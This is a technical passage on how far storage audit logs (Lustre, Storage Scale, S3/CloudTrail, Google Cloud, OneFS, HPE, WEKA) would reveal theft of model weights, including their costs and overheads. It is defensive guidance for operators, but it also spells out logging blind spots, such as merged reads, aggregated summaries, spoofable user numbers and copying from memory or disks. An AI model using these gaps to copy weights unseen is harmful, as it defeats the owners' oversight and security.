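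The identity in the events can also be less specific than on an ordinary file system. By default, large reads reach the bucket under the role of the machine that mounted the file system. In another configuration, S3 Files reads the bucket under its own service role, as AWS re:Post's *Mounting Amazon S3 Files on EC2 Instances in Private Subnets* explains, and that role alone does not show which machine received the data. Neither role identifies a user on the machine, so if several people share it, the records are less informative than Lustre's, which at least contain a user number.

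Large reads also bypass some of the protection of file permissions. AWS's *Prerequisites for S3 Files* warns that when a machine reads directly from the bucket, access depends only on the role's permissions and the bucket's policy, not on the permissions of individual files. The operator should therefore restrict the role to the prefixes the machine needs. Otherwise, somebody who cannot open a shard through the file system may still be able to fetch it from S3, though the trail would record the fetch.

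### Five-minute summaries and Insights

A busy checkpoint bucket can produce too many events to search easily. On 19 November 2025, AWS (2025) introduced aggregated events, which condense a trail's data events into five-minute summaries. An administrator can have CloudTrail summarise them by operation, resource or user.

AWS's *Aggregating data events* includes a sample summary for the window from 19:20 to 19:25. It lists 1,000 `PutObject` calls, of which 800 went to one bucket, 150 to a second and 50 to a third. The sample has no object keys, network addresses, session names or byte counts, and no times within the window. AWS says this type of summary also covers callers and sources, but the sample has no fields for either.

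Losing those details can hide the theft of a checkpoint. Suppose a training job restarts and makes 140,000 fetches from a bucket in five minutes, while a thief makes 20,000 to copy the export from the same bucket. A summary like AWS's sample would report 160,000 `GetObject` calls to one bucket, which could pass for a slightly larger restart. The individual events would show which calls were for the export files and where they came from. A summary by user might also separate the two, but only if the thief was not using the training job's role.

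CloudTrail creates the summaries in addition to the individual events, so turning them on loses no information. But a site loses detail if it saves money by keeping only the summaries for long periods. An investigation that starts a year after a theft could then establish that a bucket was busy one evening, but not which files anyone had fetched.

A day after introducing aggregated events, AWS extended CloudTrail Insights from management events to data events. Insights establishes the normal rate of calls and errors in an account and creates an event when the rate departs from it. According to AWS (2025), it also supplies the data events from the unusual period, so an investigator can move from the alert to the individual reads. Insights does not measure the volume of data, so a program that fetched each export file in a single request, making 200 calls instead of 20,000 for the same 2 TB,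 would be much less noticeable.

### Google Cloud's Data Access audit logs

Google Cloud divides its audit logs in a similar way. Admin Activity logs record configuration changes and are always on, while Data Access logs record object reads and, for Cloud Storage, are off until an administrator enables them. Data Access entries identify the account that made a request, which Google's usage logs do not. Administrators can exempt particular accounts from Data Access logging, which carries the same risk as excluding a role in CloudTrail. Google also generates no Data Access entries for publicly accessible objects, whereas CloudTrail can log anonymous reads. If someone made a bucket of weights public by mistake, the Data Access logs could not show who had downloaded them.

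## What a record of an opened file does not say

An open record for a checkpoint shard shows that a program opened the file under some account and from some machine. It does not show how much of the file the program read, and the account may not identify a person. Some storage products also record the number of bytes read. On Lustre, an operator can estimate the amount from counters that the servers keep for other purposes.

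### Reading a header and copying a shard

Suppose each 14 GB shard begins with a 40 KB header that lists its contents. An engineer runs a tool that opens a shard, reads the header and closes the file. Later, another program, run from the same account and machine, opens the same shard, reads all 14 GB and closes it. If open records are switched on, Lustre writes one `OPEN` and one `CLOSE` record for each program. Apart from the record numbers and times, the two pairs of records can be identical.

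Lustre's metadata server cannot log how much data a client reads, because the client fetches the data directly from the data servers. Buisson (2017) describes the changelog as containing Lustre activity "as seen by MDS", the metadata server. In Storage Scale 5.1.0, the `CLOSE` record also omitted the amount read, but an S3 access log gives the bytes sent for each request.

The times of the open and close records set an upper limit on how much data the machine fetched. A machine with one 200-gigabit connection can receive at most 25 GB a second, so it needs at least 0.56 seconds to fetch a 14 GB file. If the file was open for only 0.01 seconds, the machine can have fetched no more than 250 MB. That rules out a full copy from the servers, but a program could still have copied data already in the machine's memory. A long interval proves little, since a program may read only the header and leave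 the file open for hours.

Neither record shows where the data went next. The program may have loaded it into GPU memory, written it to a local disk or sent it to another machine. If the program wrote a copy to the same Lustre file system, the changelog should contain a record of the new file. If the copy went elsewhere, the investigator needs logs from the client, the network or the destination.

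### What a user number proves

An intruder who controls a client can normally falsify the user number in a Lustre record, and the client does not have to belong to the operator. *Lustre Kerberos Update* (Buisson, 2023) explains that without authentication, any machine on the cluster's network can mount the file system if it knows the names of the management server and the file system. A record with the user number 2001 therefore proves only that a machine sent a request under that number.

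NFS has the same weakness in its usual configuration. Oracle's *NFS Authentication and Encryption Options* (2017) warns that the default method, AUTH_SYS, passes user and group numbers without authenticating them, and that anyone with root access on a client can easily defeat it. This weakness also affects other products' audit logs when machines connect to the storage over NFS.

Lustre offers two stronger methods, shared-secret keys and Kerberos.

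| Setup | What the client must have | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | A network connection and the right names | Whether the machine and user number are genuine |
| Shared-secret key | The key for its group of machines | Which machine in the group it is, and who the user is |
| Kerberos | Credentials for the machine and for each user | Whether someone else used those credentials |

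Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, describes how a server looks up a client's group, or nodemap, from its network address and checks the connection request against that group's shared-secret key. The server refuses a machine that falsely claims an address from another group, because the machine lacks that group's key. But all machines in a group share one key, so the key alone does not stop one from posing as another. The key also authenticates only machines, so it does not verify the user number that the client sends.

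In 2025, Buisson was working on an option to identify a group by its key instead of by addresses. Administrators would no longer have to update address lists when a tenant's machines changed. But Lustre would accept any machine that presented the key, unless an administrator had banned its address, so a stolen key might work from an unexpected machine. Defenders who adopt this option should compare the addresses in records of opened files with a list of the machines that are supposed to have the key.

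Under Kerberos, a separate server issues credentials to each user and to each client machine, with the machine's credentials tied to its host name. A record for user 2001 is then good evidence that someone had that user's credentials on an authorised machine. It does not prove that the user was at the keyboard, because the client caches the credentials, and an intruder with root access could use them until they expire.

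Buisson measured no loss of bandwidth from Kerberos authentication, but metadata operations such as opening files slowed by 5 to 10%. Lustre's Kerberos code had been so neglected that it barely compiled, and it crashed when administrators turned it on. He recommends using Kerberos from Lustre 2.16 onward, the first release after the code was repaired.

### Translated user numbers

Lustre can also translate the user numbers that clients send. According to Lustre Wiki's *UID/GID Mapping*, this prevents collisions when organisations with separate user lists share a file system. If two companies each have a user 501, and these are different people, an administrator can map them to 10501 and 20501. The records then distinguish the two accounts, but the translation does not verify that the numbers the clients sent are genuine.

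Mapping can also merge accounts. *GSS Shard key Update and Using UID* (Simms, 2015) gives the example of a Mr Bird, who is user 501 on one system and 8433 on another, and whom Lustre maps to user 21150 in both cases. This is harmless because both accounts are his. Squashing, in which Lustre replaces every user number that has no mapping with a single default number, is a bigger problem. Buisson shows that Lustre does this for groups of clients that administrators have not marked as trusted, so a squashed number may stand for everyone on those machines.

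An investigator therefore needs the mapping that was in effect when the file was read, and operators should archive it with the changelog. They should also open a test file from a mapped client to see whether the changelog contains the original number or the translated one.

### Shared accounts and machines

Even with Kerberos, a record for a service account does not show which of the forty engineers who can start jobs under it was responsible. An engineer may also log in under a personal account and then switch to the shared one. An IBM support answer about AIX describes a similar case, in which a user had set up auditing of one account's file opens. No opens appeared when the account's owner switched to root before editing a file, because the audit system attributes the operation to the new account.

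Linux's audit system, which runs on the client, also records a login user number that normally stays the same when a user switches accounts. An investigator can use it to connect a service account to the engineer who logged in, unless a scheduler started the program.

A machine's address narrows the search only to the people and programs that were using the machine. Dozens of engineers may share a login machine, and a large computing machine may run several jobs at once. Counting addresses can also overestimate the number of machines involved. HPE's *Common Features of Audit Logs for File System, Table, and Stream Operations* warns that a machine with several network addresses may produce several entries for one operation, each with a different address.

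### Audit logs in OneFS, HPE Data Fabric and WEKA

Three other storage systems that spread data over many servers make different choices about what to record.

| | Dell OneFS | HPE Data Fabric | WEKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records opens | Yes | No separate event | Yes, but omits some repeats |
| Records reads | First read after each open | Yes, but merges repeats | No |
| Records closes | Yes | No separate event | Yes |
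| Records bytes read | Total, when the file closes | No | No |
| Identifies the user | User number and security identifier | User number | User and group numbers |
| Identifies the machine | Network address | Network address | Network address and host name |

Dell OneFS comes closest to recording how much a program read. Dell's *Isilon OneFS*, last updated in March 2026, lists two fields in the close event, `bytesRead` and `numberOfReads`, which give the totals since the program opened the file. `bytesRead` would be about 40,000 for the header tool from the earlier example and 14 billion for the copying program.

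OneFS also has a read event, but the event and its `bytesRead` field cover only the first read after an open. If the copying program read the shard in 1 MiB pieces, the read event would show 1 MiB and the close event 14 GB. An investigator who searched only for read events would badly underestimate how much the program copied. OneFS also records the total only when the program closes the file, which could be weeks later for software that serves a model.

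Like S3's log, the close event does not record positions within the file, so it cannot show whether the same part was read repeatedly. Dell's list covers all versions of OneFS, but some values exist only in certain versions. An operator should therefore read a file of known size over each protocol in use and check the resulting records.

HPE Data Fabric records reads, so its log is more informative than one that contains only opens. HPE's *Auditing Data Access Operations* lists `READ` as an event for files, though administrators can exclude it. The sample `READ` entry in HPE's *Example Log Entries for Audited File System Operations* contains the time, user number, network address, file identifier, volume and status. HPE states that the log omits the number of bytes. The header tool and the copying program would therefore both appear as readers of the shard, with no record of how much data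 each one read.

WEKA's log is off by default. WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management*, for version 5.0, explains that the system records the first time a program opens a file, and records later opens only if the type of access changes or the access moves to another node. The rule does not mention a change of user, so an operator should test whether a second account on the same node leaves its own open record. WEKA describes no such omission for closes, so if the log shows more closes than opens, some opens may be missing.

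WEKA's `read` category covers only listing the contents of directories, so the administrator of a checkpoint store has to select `open` and preferably `close`. WEKA looks up the file's path shortly after the operation. If the training software renames the checkpoint's directory between the operation and the lookup, the record contains the new path, and the investigator has to follow the file's number through the rename records.

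WEKA makes gaps in its log easier to notice. Each node sends a regular heartbeat message, and a `LOST_AUDIT` record indicates that the system may have lost events and gives the estimated start and end of the loss. If no reads appear during that period, the investigator knows not to treat their absence as evidence that none happened.

### HPE's example of three reads

HPE Data Fabric coalesces repeated reads, which means it merges them into one record. After logging a read of a file, it logs no more reads of that file from the same network address by the same user and group until a set interval has passed.

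HPE illustrates the rule with a program that reads one file at 0, 3 and 6 minutes:

| Interval | Read at 0 minutes | Read at 3 minutes | Read at 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Logged | Logged | Logged |
| 4 minutes | Logged | Omitted | Logged |
| 6 minutes or more | Logged | Omitted | Omitted |

If the interval is 4 minutes, the system omits the second read, which comes 3 minutes after the logged one, and records the third, which comes 6 minutes after it. The system would also record a write at any of these times, because HPE treats it as a different operation.

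The default interval is 60 minutes. Suppose an evaluation job reads a shard at 09:14, and at 09:50 an intruder on the same machine uses the job's account to copy that shard. The log contains only the 09:14 read, which looks like part of the evaluation. An intruder who used another machine or account would leave a separate record. Lustre's rule is less informative because it can merge opens from different machines.

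The missing records also make it impossible to count reads. A single HPE record may represent one read of a header or thousands of reads that together covered the whole shard. Shortening the interval shows more precisely when activity took place, but not how much there was.

### Byte counts on Lustre servers

A storage system can connect bytes to file names if one server handles both. Oracle's *Protocol*, which documents monitoring on a storage appliance, describes a display that breaks down a single client's NFS traffic by file name. Lustre, however, handles file names and bytes on different servers.

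An early Lustre design called for a broader audit log that would cover clients, metadata servers and data servers, or any subset of them. In *Log creation/deletion of files?*, Murrell (2009) told a user that audit logs had existed on a separate branch of the code but were not on the roadmap at the time.

Job statistics can supply part of the missing information, and they use the same job identifiers that changelog records can contain. According to Lustre's manual, the data servers add up each job's reads and the bytes they transferred. In one of the manual's samples, a job made 974 reads totalling about 92 MB. *who ate my iops* (2024) shows a sample in which one job had read about 1.76 PB from a single storage target, one of the volumes where data servers keep file contents. Neither sample includes file names.

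Lustre's job statistics are off by default, and Google Cloud's *Lustre commands* confirms this for Google's managed Lustre service. A user's process can also supply a false job identifier. This problem is not limited to Lustre, since VAST Data's *Job-ID Tagging* describes an NFS client that also reads the job identifier from the process's environment.

Lustre can label a job's statistics with the program's name and the user number, as in `python3.2001`, instead of the scheduler's job number, but every Python program under that account then shares one total. By default, Lustre also drops a job's statistics after ten minutes of inactivity. Since a machine could in principle read the whole 2 TB export in 80 seconds, a monitoring program should save the statistics every minute or so.

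The data servers also keep byte counts for each client connection. Lustre lists these counts by the client's network address, as Lustre Wiki's *Lustre Monitoring and Statistics Guide* describes. The counts do not depend on an identifier from the user's process, but they combine everything the client machine reads.

Disk activity is not a reliable substitute, because data servers keep recently used data in memory. Dilger (2018) explains that a read from this memory appears in the request counters but not in the disk counters. A thief could therefore copy shards that a training job has just loaded without causing any disk activity.

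The client keeps its own counter, `read_bytes`, which Lustre Wiki's *Lustre IO Monitoring* describes as the total that applications have read. It should therefore include data that came from the machine's memory and that the servers did not send again. The page lists memory-mapped access, which some software uses to load weights, as a separate count of operations, so `read_bytes` may omit data read that way.

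Paul (2019) describes two clusters that used client counters to measure jobs. The scheduler recorded the counts on each machine before and after a job, added up the differences and saved the total in a database. This works well if a job has its machines to itself. But an intruder with root access to a client could reset its counter, so the servers' counts are better evidence.

### Matching byte counts to open records

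An investigator can match a byte count to an open record by time and client address. Suppose the changelog shows that a machine opened one shard at 09:14 and no other file around that time. If the data servers' count for that machine rose by 40 KB, the program probably read only the header. A rise of 2 GB would fit an evaluation job that read only the weights, and 14 GB would fit a full copy of the shard. The count may not exactly match what the program read, because Lustre clients can fetch data in advance and serve repeat reads from memory.

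The match is less certain when a job opens many files. Suppose a job opened all 1,000 shards and the data servers sent it 2 TB. It may have read the 2 GB of weights in every shard, which is enough to run the model. Or it may have read 142 shards in full and part of another, which would yield only about a seventh of the weights.

File locations can help distinguish these cases. By default, Lustre stores each file on a single storage target. If the 1,000 shards are spread evenly over 100 targets, each holds ten. A job that read the weights in every shard would have read 20 GB from each target, while one that copied whole shards would have read mostly multiples of 14 GB. This method requires a list of where the shards were before the training job deleted them. It works poorly if the operator spread each shard over many targets, or if the job also read large amounts of other data.

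A very low total is easier to interpret. If a job opened all 1,000 shards but received only 40 MB from the data servers, it cannot have fetched the model from them during that time. It could still have read a copy from the machine's own memory, so the investigator would need to know whether an earlier job had loaded the shards there.

Byte counts can also reveal machines missing from the changelog because Lustre merged their opens. After a restart on 500 machines, the data servers' counts show how much each machine received. If a machine outside the 500 also received 14 GB at that time, it is worth investigating, although it may have been reading an unrelated file whose open record Lustre had merged with another.

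## What logging costs in speed, space and money

Logging reads of a checkpoint usually adds little overhead, because even a very large checkpoint consists of relatively few big files. Logging reads of training data can add far more, since a job may open millions of small files. On Lustre and Storage Scale, logging slows file opens and uses disk space for the records. AWS collects S3's records in the background, so logging there should cost money but not slow access.

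### How much auditing slows Lustre

The most detailed published test is still in Buisson's 2017 presentation for DDN. His metadata server had two Xeon processors, 256 GB of memory and mirrored SSDs, and 32 client machines sent it requests. The clients could saturate the metadata target (MDT) even without auditing. With auditing on, the changelog file became the bottleneck.

In his written conclusions, Buisson did not say how much slower the server became. For workloads with many metadata operations, he suggested moving the changelog to a separate device or into memory. The separate device is better for an audit trail because a crash could erase records in memory that the audit reader had not yet collected.

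A later figure, a loss of about 5% in metadata performance, is much less reliable. It comes from a mailing list thread in January 2023, where Rémi, who was setting up the policy engine Robinhood, asked how much changelogs slow Lustre down. One respondent recalled presentations that mentioned the 5%. He had never measured the effect precisely but thought it was too small for users to notice. He added that auditing is heavier than the default mask, so the 5% probably doesn't include open records. There seems to be no later public measurement that includes them, and Lustre's code and hardware have both changed since 2017.

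Operators can measure the slowdown with mdtest, a common benchmark for metadata operations. Lockwood explains that its "file read" test by default only opens and closes each file, without reading anything. This makes it a good test for open records, because nearly all the work is in operations that Lustre logs. Running it with open records off and then on shows the worst-case slowdown. Each process should use different test files, because otherwise Lustre may merge repeated opens and the test would understate the slowdown.

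In one of Lockwood's sample runs, two processes opened and closed about 37,000 files a second. With auditing on, that would produce 74,000 records, or about 9 MB, every second. An SSD can easily write that much, so the volume of data is unlikely to explain Buisson's bottleneck. The extra disk write for each open is a likelier cause, since all these writes go to one journal.

### What slower opens mean for a training job

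Loading a checkpoint requires few file opens for the amount of data it moves. If logging halved the rate of file opens in Lockwood's sample run, opening 1,000 shards once would take 0.05 seconds instead of 0.03. If each of 1,000 machines opened every shard, the million opens would take 54 seconds instead of 27, a noticeable delay but one that would occur only when the job restarted. Opening 10 million training files would take nine minutes instead of four and a half, spread over the time the job takes to work through them.

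Auditing on the client can slow each open more. *Linux audit performance impact* (Viswanath, 2015) reports a test at HP in which a machine handled 200,000 open and close calls a second without auditing but only 3,000 with it. The result is old and comes from a program that did almost nothing else, so it is weak evidence about current versions of Linux. Even so, the slowdown adds only about a third of a millisecond to each call, so a machine that opened and closed all 1,000 shards would take about two thirds of a second longer.

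### How much space the records take

Buisson also measured how the changelog grew as a program created 10,000 files, read them and removed them. The table gives the growth at each step, calculated from his running totals.

| Step | Records added | Bytes added | Bytes per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create 10,000 files | 30,000 | 3,755,824 | 125 |
| Read the files | 20,000 | 2,340,624 | 117 |
| Remove the files | 10,000 | 1,364,992 | 136 |

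Records of reads are the smallest, probably because they contain no file names. Buisson recommends reserving 125 bytes per record on the MDT, slightly more than reads need.

Long file names and paths can make records much larger. *Filesystem Modification Events*, from the documentation of BeeGFS, another parallel file system, lists record sizes from about 72 bytes for a file with a one-letter name to about 8,287 bytes for renaming a file with a 4,096-character name. A 1 GiB queue can therefore hold between 130,000 and 15 million events. Checkpoint paths are usually short, so their records should be near the minimum size.

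Storage Scale's records are larger than Lustre's because they are JSON text with more than twenty named fields. Hannappel and colleagues show a sample record of about 620 characters, five times Buisson's figure for Lustre. The next table applies both sizes to three workloads, assuming that every open and close creates a record.

| Workload | Records | Lustre | Storage Scale, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
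| One program opens each of 1,000 shards once | 2,000 | 250 kB | 1.2 MB |
| 1,000 machines each open every shard | 2 million | 250 MB | 1.2 GB |
| A job opens 10 million small files once each | 20 million | 2.5 GB | 12.4 GB |

On Lustre, the second row is an upper limit, because merging overlapping opens could reduce the restart to as few as 2,000 records. Storage Scale does not merge them, so 2 million is realistic there. The small files in the third row are all different, so Lustre would have nothing to merge.

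At the rates in Buisson's test, creating 1,000 checkpoint shards and later removing them would add 4,000 records, or 500 kB, to the log. A job that did this every hour would add 12 MB a day, or about 4.4 GB a year. A job that read the 10 million small files once a day would add over 900 GB a year.

Some training data comes in large files. If the operator packed the same data into 10,000 large files, reading each file once would create 20,000 Lustre records, or 2.5 MB. At a site that stores its data this way, logs of the whole file system might take up hardly more space than logs of the checkpoints alone.

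### Keeping up with the records

Uncollected changelog records take up more space on the MDT when readers collect them slowly. In *Icicle*, Pan, Chard and colleagues (2026) tested a program that uses changelogs to maintain a searchable file index. The program could receive about 35,000 records a second from Lustre running on small cloud servers with a single MDT. At that rate, a reader would collect the 2 million records of a large restart in about a minute and the 20 million records of the small files in under ten minutes.

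Looking up the path for every record was far slower. Each lookup took about 10 milliseconds, and a version of the program that relied on lookups handled only 391 to 565 records a second. At 500 records a second, processing the large restart would take over an hour, and processing the small files would take about 11 hours.

An audit reader can avoid most of this work by caching the paths it has already found. The 2 million restart records refer to only 1,000 shards, so 1,000 lookups, taking about ten seconds, would be enough. Caching does not help with 10 million different files. For those, the reader can save the identifiers of checkpoint shards as the shards are created, look up paths only for records that match, and store the other records without paths.

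Other work on each record also takes time. In a test where 32 threads opened, read and closed random files, Pan and colleagues' program handled about 5,400 records a second with one MDT and over 23,000 with four. They attribute the lower speed to keeping track of directories, which could also involve fetching a file's attributes. An audit reader that only saves the records should be faster.

The program can also discard open records early, because Pan and colleagues regard them as numerous and low in information. An index of existing files can do without them, since it doesn't change when somebody reads a file. But a defender needs these records, so a site that already runs such a program may still need a separate reader for auditing.

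The University of Cambridge used Robinhood only to track how much storage its users occupied, but Dawes reports that the database behind it was still too slow to keep up. So when the site expanded, the staff added a new file system with a second database to share the load. They eventually had five file systems on one pair of metadata servers. An operator planning an audit archive should therefore test how fast its database can take in records, as well as how fast Lustre can write them.

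### Storage Scale's overhead

No one seems to have independently measured how much file audit logging slows Storage Scale. Hannappel and colleagues say that removing the message queue in version 5.1.0 reduced the overhead, but they give no figures. The older design, with the message queue, also needed local disk space. IBM linked this requirement to performance improvements in version 5.0.2 and recommended 40 GB per audited file system, twice the minimum.

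Every audited operation requires a record, so Hannappel and colleagues recommend logging only the events and filesets of interest. They also recommend keeping the audit fileset on SSDs, because faster writes reduce competition for resources while the nodes buffer records. If a restart on a thousand nodes produced 1.2 GB of records within a minute, the nodes would together write about 20 MB a second to the audit fileset.

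Pan and colleagues also tested Storage Scale, but with clustered watch folder instead of audit logging. Their program read about 55,700 events a second from one fileset and 279,500 from five. These figures measure how fast a program can process events from the customer's Kafka queue, not how much the users' work slowed down.

Audit code has slowed file access even on systems with auditing turned off. IBM (2023) fixed a defect that ran parts of the audit code on such systems, causing long waits for users who accessed files over NFS through Ganesha. Simple commands such as listing a directory could trigger the delay. The fix, in version 5.1.2.10, stopped that code from running. IBM rated the problem as high importance and offered no workaround.

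The defect also means that older performance tests may understate how much auditing slows NFS access. On an affected version, access was already too slow with auditing off, so a comparison with auditing on would have shown too small a difference. A new test on a fixed version, with mdtest or a real checkpoint restart, would be more reliable.

### What AWS charges

According to AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2*, CloudTrail costs $0.10 per 100,000 data events, with no free allowance. CloudTrail writes one event per request, so the price of logging a read depends on how large a part the software fetches with each request. The table compares the 100 MB parts of the earlier examples with 8 MiB parts. The 8 MiB size is an assumption that operators can check against their own software.

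| Activity | Events with 8 MiB parts | Price | Events with 100 MB parts | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the 14 TB checkpoint once | 1.67 million | $1.67 | 140,000 | $0.14 |
| Copy the 2 TB export once | 238,000 | $0.24 | 20,000 | $0.02 |
| Load the export on 1,000 groups of servers | 238 million | $238 | 20 million | $20 |
| Save a checkpoint every hour for a day | 40 million | $40 | 3.4 million | $3.36 |
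| Fetch 10 million small files once | 10 million | $10 | 10 million | $10 |

Logging a theft of the whole export would cost at most 24 cents. A training job that restarted once a day for three months would add about $150 if it loaded its checkpoint in the smaller parts. Logging can cost more during deployment than during training, because every group of machines that serves the model has to load its own copy of the weights.

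Logging checkpoint saves can also cost more than logging reads, because the software uploads a large object in parts and CloudTrail can log each part as a separate request. Logging only reads avoids this charge, but the trail would then not show who overwrote or deleted a checkpoint. S3's server access log can cover those operations for the price of storing the log files, but S3 does not guarantee that it will deliver every record.

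AWS gives no free copies of data events, so two trails that log the same reads should cost twice as much as one. AWS therefore advises checking for existing trails before creating a new one. The five-minute summaries described earlier also cost extra. To save money, AWS suggests excluding frequent requests of little value, such as `HeadObject`, which returns an object's attributes, such as its size, but not its contents. Excluding `HeadObject` wouldn't hide the copying of weights, but it could hide someone looking around beforehand.

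Storing the events costs extra. AWS suggests moving the log files to cheaper storage after 90 days, archive storage after 180 days and the cheapest archive after a year, and optionally deleting them after seven years. But an investigator has to restore archived files before searching them. A company that expects to investigate thefts a year after they happen may prefer to keep the events for its checkpoint buckets in ordinary storage, since they take up little space.

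AWS charges only for storage when it delivers server access logs to a bucket. If a line is about 500 bytes, loading the checkpoint in 8 MiB parts would produce about 0.8 GB of log text. AWS charges by the gigabyte to deliver logs to CloudWatch Logs, and the rate falls as the volume rises. CloudWatch compresses the records before storing them, so a site pays to store much less data than it pays to deliver. Mirroring the records to database tables adds no storage charge, but querying the tables costs money.

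### Logging only the checkpoints

On a parallel file system, logging only the checkpoints can avoid nearly all the overhead. In the earlier examples, reading 10 million small files creates 10,000 times as many log records as opening each shard once, and ten times as many as a restart in which each of 1,000 machines opens every shard. Whether a site can do this depends on how its storage system selects what to log.

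| System | Smallest unit for which an operator can log reads | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lustre | Metadata target (MDT) | Checkpoints on their own MDT |
| Storage Scale | Fileset | Checkpoints in their own fileset |
| S3 server access logs | Bucket | Checkpoints in their own bucket |
| CloudTrail data events | Key prefix or single object | A selector for the checkpoint keys |

Lustre is the least convenient of the four because its changelog mask selects types of operation, not paths. Filtering the records after collecting them saves archive space but does not reduce the load on the metadata server, which has already written them. Excluding groups of clients does not help either, since the machines that read the training data are usually the ones that load the checkpoints. But each MDT has its own mask, so an operator with several MDTs can put the checkpoint directories on one of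 them and turn on open records only there. A site with a single MDT would have to put its checkpoints on a separate file system or log opens of the training data too.

On S3, the saving is smaller and may come from the checkpoints instead of the training data. With 8 MiB parts, logging one pass through the small files costs $10, while logging a day of hourly checkpoint saves costs $40. Larger parts reduce the cost of logging the checkpoints by a factor of twelve but don't change the cost for the small files. They also produce fewer records to search, though each record then shows less precisely which part of a shard somebody fetched.

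An operator who logs only selected paths also has to include the exported model and the backups. On S3, logging the example export adds only 24 cents each time somebody reads it, so there is little reason to leave it out.

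## Whether a copy of the weights would leave a record

If someone copies the weights by reading them from storage in the normal way, and the operator has turned on read logging, the storage log should contain a record. Copying them from a machine that has already loaded them, or directly from the storage servers' disks, adds nothing to that log.

Suppose an evaluation machine loads the 2 TB export at 09:14 for a scheduled test. At 15:00, somebody with access to the machine steals the weights by copying them from its memory, or from a local disk where the loading software keeps them. The storage log correctly records the 09:14 reads under the evaluation account, but it has no entry for the 15:00 copy.

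The table compares the main sources of a copy. It assumes that the operator has turned on all the logging the storage system offers.

| Source of the copy | Log with a record | What it shows | What it resembles | Other record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary read | Changelog, file audit log or object store's log | Account, machine and file, sometimes bytes | Evaluation, conversion or restart | Scheduler's list of jobs |
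| Copy request in an object store | Logs of the source bucket | Caller and object | Move to another bucket | Log of the destination |
| Replication | Log of configuration changes | Who set up the rule | Disaster recovery | List of approved destinations |
| Snapshot | Storage system's administrative log, if any | Creation of the snapshot | Routine protection against mistakes | Log of reads from the snapshot |
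| Backup | Storage log, for the backup run only | A full read by the backup account | The nightly backup | Backup system's log of restores |
| Machine that had loaded the weights | Storage log, for the original load only | The legitimate job | The legitimate job | Machine's audit log and network records |
| Storage servers or disks | None of the usual access logs | Nothing | Disk maintenance, in the disk counters | Servers' system logs and disk inventory |

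### Reads through the file system or object store

All these logs exist to record ordinary reads. A thief's read will usually look legitimate, because the thief needs an account that is allowed to read the weights, and legitimate jobs use the same accounts. Comparing the log with the scheduler's list of jobs can help. If the log shows reads by the evaluation account on a machine where no evaluation job was running, somebody else was probably using the account.

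In S3, the logging settings may still miss reads made through access points, which are additional endpoints for a bucket with their own policies. AWS's list of data events treats access points as a separate resource type from ordinary objects. An operator who uses them should fetch a test object through each one and check that CloudTrail records the read.

### Copies made inside the storage service

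A copy request in S3 moves no data through the client, so 2 TB of weights could reach another bucket while the company's network monitoring detects very little traffic. The source bucket's logs are then the best evidence of the copy. If an outsider owns the destination bucket, the company can't see that bucket's logs and won't learn who later downloaded the copy.

The most useful record of replication is the management event for the change that started it. Investigators should search for such events by their CloudTrail names, which sometimes differ from the names of the API calls. For example, the call `DeletePublicAccessBlock`, which removes an account's protection against public access, appears in CloudTrail as `DeleteAccountPublicAccessBlock`.

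A snapshot is a frozen view of a file system at one moment. Creating one usually copies no data. Instead, the storage system keeps the old blocks when somebody later changes or deletes a file. No program opens the checkpoint shards during this process, so an access log records no opens.

Snapshots also keep deleted checkpoints readable. If a training job retains only its last five checkpoints but the site keeps daily snapshots for a month, anyone who can read the snapshots can still read about thirty older checkpoints. A program has to open a checkpoint's shards to read it, but the record may not be in the usual log. If administrators mount a snapshot as a separate file system, it needs its own audit settings. They can check whether and where a record appears by opening a test file in a snapshot.

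If a thief restores the weights from a backup, the checkpoint storage has no record of it, because the thief reads them from a different system. The storage log contains only the backup account's full read each night, provided the operator hasn't exempted the backup machines from logging. The defender needs the backup system's log of restores, especially its record of which machine received the data. For tapes or disks that leave the building, the only record may be a paper or database entry of who carried them.

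### Copies from a machine that already holds the weights

If a second program opens a shard on Lustre or Storage Scale, the storage system should record a new open, even if the data comes from the machine's memory rather than the servers. Lustre may merge that record with an earlier one. If the program instead reads a copy on the machine's local disk, the storage system is not involved and does not record the read.

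The storage log is still useful in such a case because it can list the machines that held the weights. If only twelve machines loaded the export before the theft, investigators can concentrate on those twelve. This works well for a newly trained model but badly for one that the company serves to the public from thousands of machines. The list must also be complete, but it would omit any machine that the operator exempted from logging and could omit one if Lustre merged its file opens with another machine's.

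A machine's own audit log can record which programs open the local copy, but it may be off without the operator noticing. According to a security guide for SUSE Linux Enterprise Micro 5, reproduced by ATO Pathways, the system's default settings include a rule that suppresses auditing of system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. The audit software reads its rules from the top down, so this rule overrides those that follow. An operator could add a rule for the directory that holds the weights and get no records from it.

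Even with a working audit log, an intruder who controls a program that serves the model may leave no record of file access, either in storage or on the machine. The program already has the weights in memory, so it can send them elsewhere without opening a file.

In that case the defender depends on network records. Network equipment can log the addresses, times and number of bytes for each connection. These flow records do not show what the data was, but the volume can rule out a full copy. A machine that serves a language model mostly sends out text, which is little data, while the weights take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each. If none of the twelve machines has sent out more than a few gigabytes in total since loading the export, nobody can have copied the whole model from them over the network. The flow records must also cover traffic inside the cluster, because a thief may first have moved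 the weights to another of the company's machines.

### Access beneath the file system

A parallel file system stores its data on ordinary server disks, so someone with full control of the servers can read the disks directly, without opening files through the file system. Lustre's metadata server takes no part in such a read, so it writes no changelog record. Storage Scale's audit events come from file operations, so a direct read should not produce one either.

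Spreading the files over many servers offers some protection. If the shards are spread evenly across 100 storage targets, an intruder who takes over a server with one target gets only 1% of the model. This doesn't help against an administrator, who usually has the same rights on all the servers.

Evidence of such access has to come from outside the file system. The servers' system logs can show who logged in and which programs they ran, unless the intruder has altered the logs. The disk counters are a rougher check. If the disks delivered 14 TB more in a day than the servers sent to clients, some program on the servers must have read the difference. Those reads may have been harmless, because integrity checks and rebuilds after a disk failure also read large amounts of data. Operators can usually find those operations in the maintenance schedule.

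Disks can also leave the building, for example when a technician replaces a faulty one. An inventory of serial numbers shows that a disk is missing, and encryption makes its contents useless without the key. S3 has encrypted every new object by default since January 2023, with keys that AWS manages. This protects the data if a disk is stolen, but not from a caller with permission to read the object, since S3 decrypts the data before sending it. The customer also can't check what happens to the underlying hardware, because CloudTrail covers calls to AWS's interfaces, not work on its disks.

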